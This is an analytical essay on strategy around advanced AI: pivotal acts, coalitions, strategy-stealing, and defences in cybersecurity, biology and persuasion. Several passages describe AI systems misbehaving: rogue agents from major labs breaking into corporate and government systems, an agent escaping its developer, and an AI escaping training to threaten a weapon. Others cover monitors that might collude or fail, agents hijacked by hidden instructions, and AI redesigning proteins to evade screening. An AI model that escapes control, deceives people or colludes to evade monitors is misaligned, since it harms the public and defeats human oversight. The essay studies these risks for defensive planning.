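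The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. In that model, enmity makes a disaster more likely, and a company that expects the winner to destroy its computers will think a rival's victory much worse than it otherwise would. Rivals might also strike first. In Sytsma's simulations with self-reinforcing progress, strong measures to hold the leader back prevented extreme dominance in about a quarter of cases if the follower acted early, but in only 12 per cent if it waited until the leader was five times richer.

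Critch agrees that humanity should be able to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies planning to do it themselves. A company could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders long before it has AGI, and help them regulate AI. Some readers replied that this assumes institutions will listen, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. They have a point, but the American government has since shown that governments can act on such evidence, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models in June 2026.

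### Many AIs instead of one

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann reject the search for a perfect ruler. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper's complaint that political thinkers had long asked who should rule, when they should have asked whether anyone needs to rule alone. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines with different aims. It has no single goal, but voluntary exchange tends to move it in directions that benefit the participants.

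One argument against relying on a first mover is that if people can control the first AGI well enough to give it good goals, they can also prevent it from taking over. On this view, they should use that control to release many AIs at once, working for different owners and keeping each other in check. They would then not have to settle what humanity really wants before a deadline.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it assumes that whoever controls the first AGI will choose to share it. Living alongside large companies and states is also weak evidence that people can live among superintelligences, because companies and states consist of people and still need them. Peterson and colleagues admit that if all sides can design a powerful weapon or defence before anyone can build it, whoever can build it first may attack out of fear that another side will. They see "no simple answer" to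 this problem.

For advanced nanotechnology, they propose automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal information to people only when someone crosses a limit agreed in advance. The finished system would have "an effective monopoly of force". By Bostrom's broad definition, it could itself be a singleton, though it would have no single owner.

### Acting with consent

Critch's own alternative comes close to this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many states and companies each build part of an "AI immune system", so that no single organisation would change the world alone. The system would include much more secure computers, as well as devices that could shut down hardware running rogue AIs. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be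 frank about how frightening any effective plan would be, and that Critch's plan was too vague for anyone to tell whether it was less frightening. This challenge is fair, and it also applies to a treaty with inspections.

Defenders of a pivotal act make a similar point about public projects. One, replying to Wei Dai, argues that an international laboratory would still put a few people in a position to seize power and expose the world to a risk that most people had not accepted. If it waited for everyone to agree, someone else would build the AI first. Another defender would support a pivotal act if its builders had a real solution, checked it several times and followed a "sane and moral process" for deciding how to govern it.

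Wei Dai answers that a small team working fast and in secret cannot do that checking. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, invited the whole field to attack it, and still found years later that an assumption was wrong. A secret team could not get public consent either, because people cannot consent to a project they don't know about.

A coalition would at least spread the power. Suppose five governments share control of an AI, any use of it needs three votes, and each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse it. The chance that three or more want to is then below 1 per cent. But voting protects nobody if the AI is secretly loyal to the government that trained it, so every member would need to be able to inspect the AI and its training.

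If the coalition also controlled the chip supply, it would need a very powerful AI mainly to find projects its inspectors had missed.

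## Can defences hold against unsafe AI systems that get built anyway?

Defenders with good AI can probably keep up with unsafe systems in cybersecurity, though badly maintained computers will remain easy targets. The outlook in biology is worse, because a dangerous germ could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine. Defence does not need cooperation from the unsafe system's developers, so it matters most where treaties, chip controls and safeguards leave gaps.

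### Good AI against bad AI

An Axios interviewer asked the computer scientist Yann LeCun about a hedge fund's trading program that might maximise its returns by buying a lot of food and destroying the rest of the world's supply. According to Gizmodo, LeCun answered that most companies also just maximise profits, and that society has checks and balances "to prevent evil from having infinite power". He has since suggested that well-funded groups could build AI to stop harmful AI, as a kind of police force.

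Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that the damage a hostile power can do depends on its strength relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, which might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) describes a similar contest between AI systems, in which a much more intelligent player can predict its opponent's strategy and make moves the opponent doesn't know about. If intelligence grows with compute, well-meaning people should win many such contests, provided they have far more compute than attackers and use it wisely.

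Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air, without putting any one government or company in charge. This approach, which he calls "d/acc" (the "d" stands mainly for "defensive"), depends less on who owns the chips.

Careful developers now have most of the compute, but they use nearly all of it to train new models and serve customers. If defenders have 100 times as much compute as attackers but use only 1 per cent of it for defence, they are defending with only as much compute as the attackers have. An attacker can also concentrate on one target, while defenders have to protect all of them.

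It is also unclear which systems count as safe. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that in 2026 rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. LeCun's police force would presumably run on models from companies like these.

Barak thinks such models can still watch one another because their misalignment is "bounded", by which he means that a model may take a forbidden shortcut in its task but does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. A second model assigned to watch it therefore has no reason to cover for it. If each monitor independently catches half of all bad actions, five monitors catch 97 per cent, but adding monitors achieves nothing if they all collude. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, but he expects to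 see warning signs first.

### Copying a rival's strategy

A more precise version of the hopeful argument uses an idea from game theory. In noughts and crosses, having an extra mark on the board never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

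Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this to competition with AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a corresponding strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning money, compute and anything else useful for many different goals. Under this assumption, if people and their aligned AIs start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

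Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that aligned AI might be less capable than unaligned AI, so that people couldn't carry out the strategies they wanted to copy. The effect of even a small handicap would grow over time. Suppose the unsafe side starts with 1 per cent of all resources. If its resources grow by 30 per cent a year and everyone else's by 20 per cent, it catches up after about 57 years. If its resources grow by 60 per cent a year instead, it catches up after about 16 years.

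People also have bodies, which makes them easier to threaten. An AI that can run on any suitable computer could threaten to poison the air, and people could not credibly make the same threat in return. Many people care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they would spend resources that the AI would invest. Christiano thinks this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the later competition. He also worries that people will hand over their resources to some unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

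Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, doubted that an obedient AI could compete, because people make mistakes and fail to understand subtle strategies. An AI that respects its user's mistakes would therefore do worse than one that pursues its own goal as well as it can. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that makes its user money and ensures that the user stays in control of it, not one that obeys an order such as "start a car company". It seemed to Wei Dai that Christiano was using a narrow idea of obedience to argue that the AI is safe and a broad one to argue that it is competitive. The objection is serious because the more freedom an AI has to interpret what its user wants, the harder it is for the user to notice that it has gone wrong.

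The assumption also concerns rivals who want to gain something. It is of little use against someone who only wants to destroy, since nobody can undo an epidemic by starting another one. Having 99 per cent of the resources then helps only if defenders can use them to stop the attack or limit the damage.

### Who has the advantage?

Attackers have the advantage when their first success does the damage, but defenders do better when an attack takes many steps and leaves traces. An attacker needs only one opening, and a hospital that keeps 99 per cent of its 500 computers up to date still has five that an attacker could use. After getting in, however, the attacker usually has more to do. The British AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, for example, has 32 steps. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, they would catch 81 per cent of such attacks before the end.

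Defenders also have to obey the law. An unsafe AI can copy itself onto other people's servers, steal money and deceive people into helping it. A company's defensive AI is not allowed to break into a stranger's computer, even to remove a harmful program. But defenders can openly hire people, call the police and ask an internet provider to cut off a machine, and courts can let them do things that would otherwise be illegal. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States without asking the owners. Arranging this took weeks, which would be too slow against an AI that spreads in minutes.

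Some damage is permanent. A company with good backups can restore its files after an attack, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again. Deaths can't be reversed, so defences against lethal attacks have to work before or during the attack.

### Does one weak spot defeat every defence?

Safety engineers often compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a threat gets through only if the holes line up. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues that layered defence can fail against AI. According to its "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if attackers can beat defenders in one domain and winning there is enough to take over the world. The domain might be hacking, manipulating people or inventing new weapons.

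The theorem is true if winning in a domain means completing a takeover despite everything anyone else does. Suppose an attacker has three separate routes to a takeover: hacking, with a 1 per cent chance of success, persuasion, also with 1 per cent, and some new weapon, with 20 per cent. An attacker who tries all three has about a 22 per cent chance overall. Perfect defences against hacking and persuasion would lower this only to 20 per cent, so defenders should focus on stopping the weapon.

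An AI that is unbeatable at hacking may still need money, materials and people to carry out a plan, so being the best at one thing is not necessarily enough. If it must get past three independent barriers and has a 20 per cent chance at each, its overall chance of success is 0.8 per cent. Strengthening any one barrier lowers that chance further.

The Observatory's example fits this second case better. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Guards could interrupt this plan at each stage. The claim is most worrying for biology, where one release might do enormous damage even if no later step succeeded. But even a terrible epidemic would not put an AI in power, because the AI would still have to defeat the survivors.

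### Eight months to prepare

The largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so everyone else has some time to prepare before it spreads. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It lasts about as long as other developers take to catch up, if the leading developer notices the danger at once, warns the right people and keeps its own model under control.

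Suppose the lag is eight months. Repairing a type of software flaw takes two months, and building a stockpile of vaccines takes 24. The table shows when each would be ready, compared with when attackers get the capability:

| What happens | Software repair | Vaccine stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts as soon as the capability appears | 6 months early | 16 months late |
| The developer notices the danger after 4 months | 2 months early | 20 months late |
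| A thief takes the model on the first day | 2 months late | 24 months late |
| Work starts 16 months before the capability appears | 22 months early | just in time |

An extra two months of lag would not save the vaccine plan, but starting two years earlier would, with time to spare. Work on slow defences therefore has to begin before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Vaccines and better ventilation would at least help against natural diseases too, so the money would not be wasted if the attack never came.

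The third row also applies when a leading company's own agent escapes, because the company then has the dangerous capability and the unsafe system on the same day. The break-ins of 2026 were examples of this. Attackers also don't need to match a frontier model in every skill. If they can get the one dangerous skill by jailbreaking a closed model or modifying an open one, the buffer may be much shorter than the average lag suggests.

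### Cybersecurity

Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies now have a strong reason to spend programmers' time on new features, because customers pay for those, while the harm from security flaws often falls on other people. Barak contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program whose creator, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since, so it now has almost none. If AI makes programming cost almost nothing, other developers could add new features and still have few errors. Eventually they might prove that important programs have no flaws of certain kinds.

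There is good evidence that AI can find software flaws and write repairs. In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used software for 70 flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. On average a repair took 45 minutes.

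Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave its model Mythos Preview to selected companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, before any general release. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, one of which had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. But at the time of the announcement, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired. That figure has surely improved since, but it shows that the delay comes after flaws are found. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it, and many free programs depend on a few volunteers.

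Installing patches is often the slowest part of fixing software flaws. Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many of their computers were out of date, although by the table's arithmetic the hospitals would have been safe for those two months. AI makes such delays more dangerous because it can quickly turn a published patch into a working attack.

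Barak expects AI agents to help here as well. A small charity or a town hall that can't afford security staff could have an agent install updates and watch the network day and night. Many systems might then share a layer of AI protection. Its makers could correct problems in one place, but a single flaw would expose everyone who used it. The agent would also need broad access to the network it protects, and attackers can sometimes hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

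Barak's view seems right for organisations that can repair their systems quickly. Attackers may have the advantage for a while because they often adopt new tools sooner, and hospitals and power companies with old equipment may stay vulnerable for years. This is a reason to give defenders strong models early and to pay for repairs at organisations that can't afford them. Barak would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into keeping AI from attackers.

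### Biology

Barak is less sure about biology. Besides information, attackers need materials, equipment and a way to avoid discovery, which is one reason biological attacks are so rare. But he thinks lack of knowledge may limit biological weapons more than any other weapon of mass destruction, because many people could obtain the materials and equipment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that attackers have the advantage, since a germ that spreads from person to person could reach the whole world before anyone had an effective defence.

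Lack of skill has so far limited the harm that groups like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo can do. The cult killed 13 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to use biological weapons killed no one. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group with AI guidance could do far more harm. They note that by early 2025, some AI systems without biological safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests.

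High scores on written tests do not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those who used its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. That summer the research group Active Site had 153 novices spend weeks on harmless laboratory tasks of the kind virologists do. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet.

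The difference between 5 and 7 per cent was not statistically significant, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling. The results suggest that handling living material was still a real obstacle in 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can guide a person through a long task.

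GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* points out that such results have to be turned into estimates of risk before they can guide decisions. It estimates the risk for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. Test results are not enough because laboratory trials don't measure how many more people would try if AI made the project look feasible. A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. If ten people a year try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.1 per cent. If AI doubles each person's chance, the total rises to 0.2 per cent. If AI also leads ten times as many people to try, it rises to 2 per cent.

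Companies that make DNA to order can stop some attackers by comparing orders with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Many of the largest companies do this voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. AI also makes the comparison harder. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. They had warned the software's makers privately before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This is a small example of defenders using an adaptation buffer well. But the update didn't catch the rest, and it did nothing about companies that don't screen.

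If an attack succeeds anyway, the outcome depends on how early doctors notice it and how fast they can respond. Laboratories can look for new germs by reading the genetic material in waste water or samples from travellers, but this monitoring covers few places and often searches only for known diseases. In 2020, Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested coronavirus vaccine, almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The international Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to reduce this to 100 days.

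If doctors notice an outbreak when 100 people have caught the disease, and the number doubles every week, about 2 million will have caught it 100 days later. Noticing it two weeks earlier would reduce that to 500,000. Governments can also slow the spread by telling people to stay at home, as they did in 2020, and good masks work against germs that nobody has identified yet. Barak expects open models to eventually provide the information that other models refuse to give, so he sees those refusals as a way to "buy time" for better detection, vaccines and protective equipment.

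The hardest case would be an organism that existing defences don't recognise at all. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms that might evade immune systems because their molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Barak has argued that 5,000 experts trying to prevent attacks with such organisms should have a good chance against 50 trying to carry them out. A critic replied that even this advantage in numbers might not be enough, because mirror bacteria could kill plants as well as people, and a working drug would not save the harvest. Neither Barak nor the critic claims to be a biologist, and nobody has built such an organism.

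### Persuasion

Defences against persuasion are weaker in one respect, because people's minds can't be patched like software. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' most important uses of AI, since it makes tailored text, video and translations very cheap to produce. But people who hear a false claim can still hear the other side later, so this harm is easier to limit than an epidemic. Persuasion is most dangerous as one step in a larger plan, for example when an AI talks an employee into giving it a password.

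### How the first major attack might happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a first major terrorist attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what caused it. The paper makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong and describes two hypothetical attacks. Its authors include Stephen Casper, who also studies safeguards in open-weight models, and Antonia Juelich.

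Casper told Pazzanese that a major attack is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. Casper predicts that a very large attack will probably involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. A developer could correct a closed model soon after an attack, but nobody could recall an open-weight one.

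The prediction covers every model except closed ones with good safeguards, so it is unlikely to turn out wrong. Governments can still use it to decide which models to examine first. Many models may belong in that group. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) describes tests by Tech Against Terrorism that three in five models failed.

Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian group Boko Haram already uses AI in its fighting and daily operations. This does not mean terrorists will use AI for exotic weapons. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology, and that many of the AI threats people fear are still hypothetical. CSIS likewise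 expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

If these sceptics are right, AI companies may be testing for the wrong kinds of attack. Casper says that companies and government institutes mainly test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but an ordinary bombing can also kill more than 50 people. An opinion article from Breaking Defense (2026) urges companies to treat conventional attacks as about equally important and to hire experts on them. That seems sensible for preventing the most likely attacks, but biological risks still deserve more attention for preventing the worst ones, because pathogens can spread from person to person.

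Small attacks might give the world time to prepare for large ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI will make biological terrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. An attack at the earlier stage would kill two people instead of one, and an alarmed government would then ban everything. The essay also considers the best objection, that such attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that no small attack might happen before large ones become possible.

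The chance of a warning depends on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose groups attempt a biological attack with AI once every five years on average, and AI goes from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand within one year. There is then an 82 per cent chance that nobody tries during that year, and therefore that there is no warning. With two attempts a year, that chance falls to 14 per cent. A warning might also come too late to help much, since a ban on new open-weight models would not remove old ones from people's computers, and a vaccine stockpile begun that day would take two years to build.
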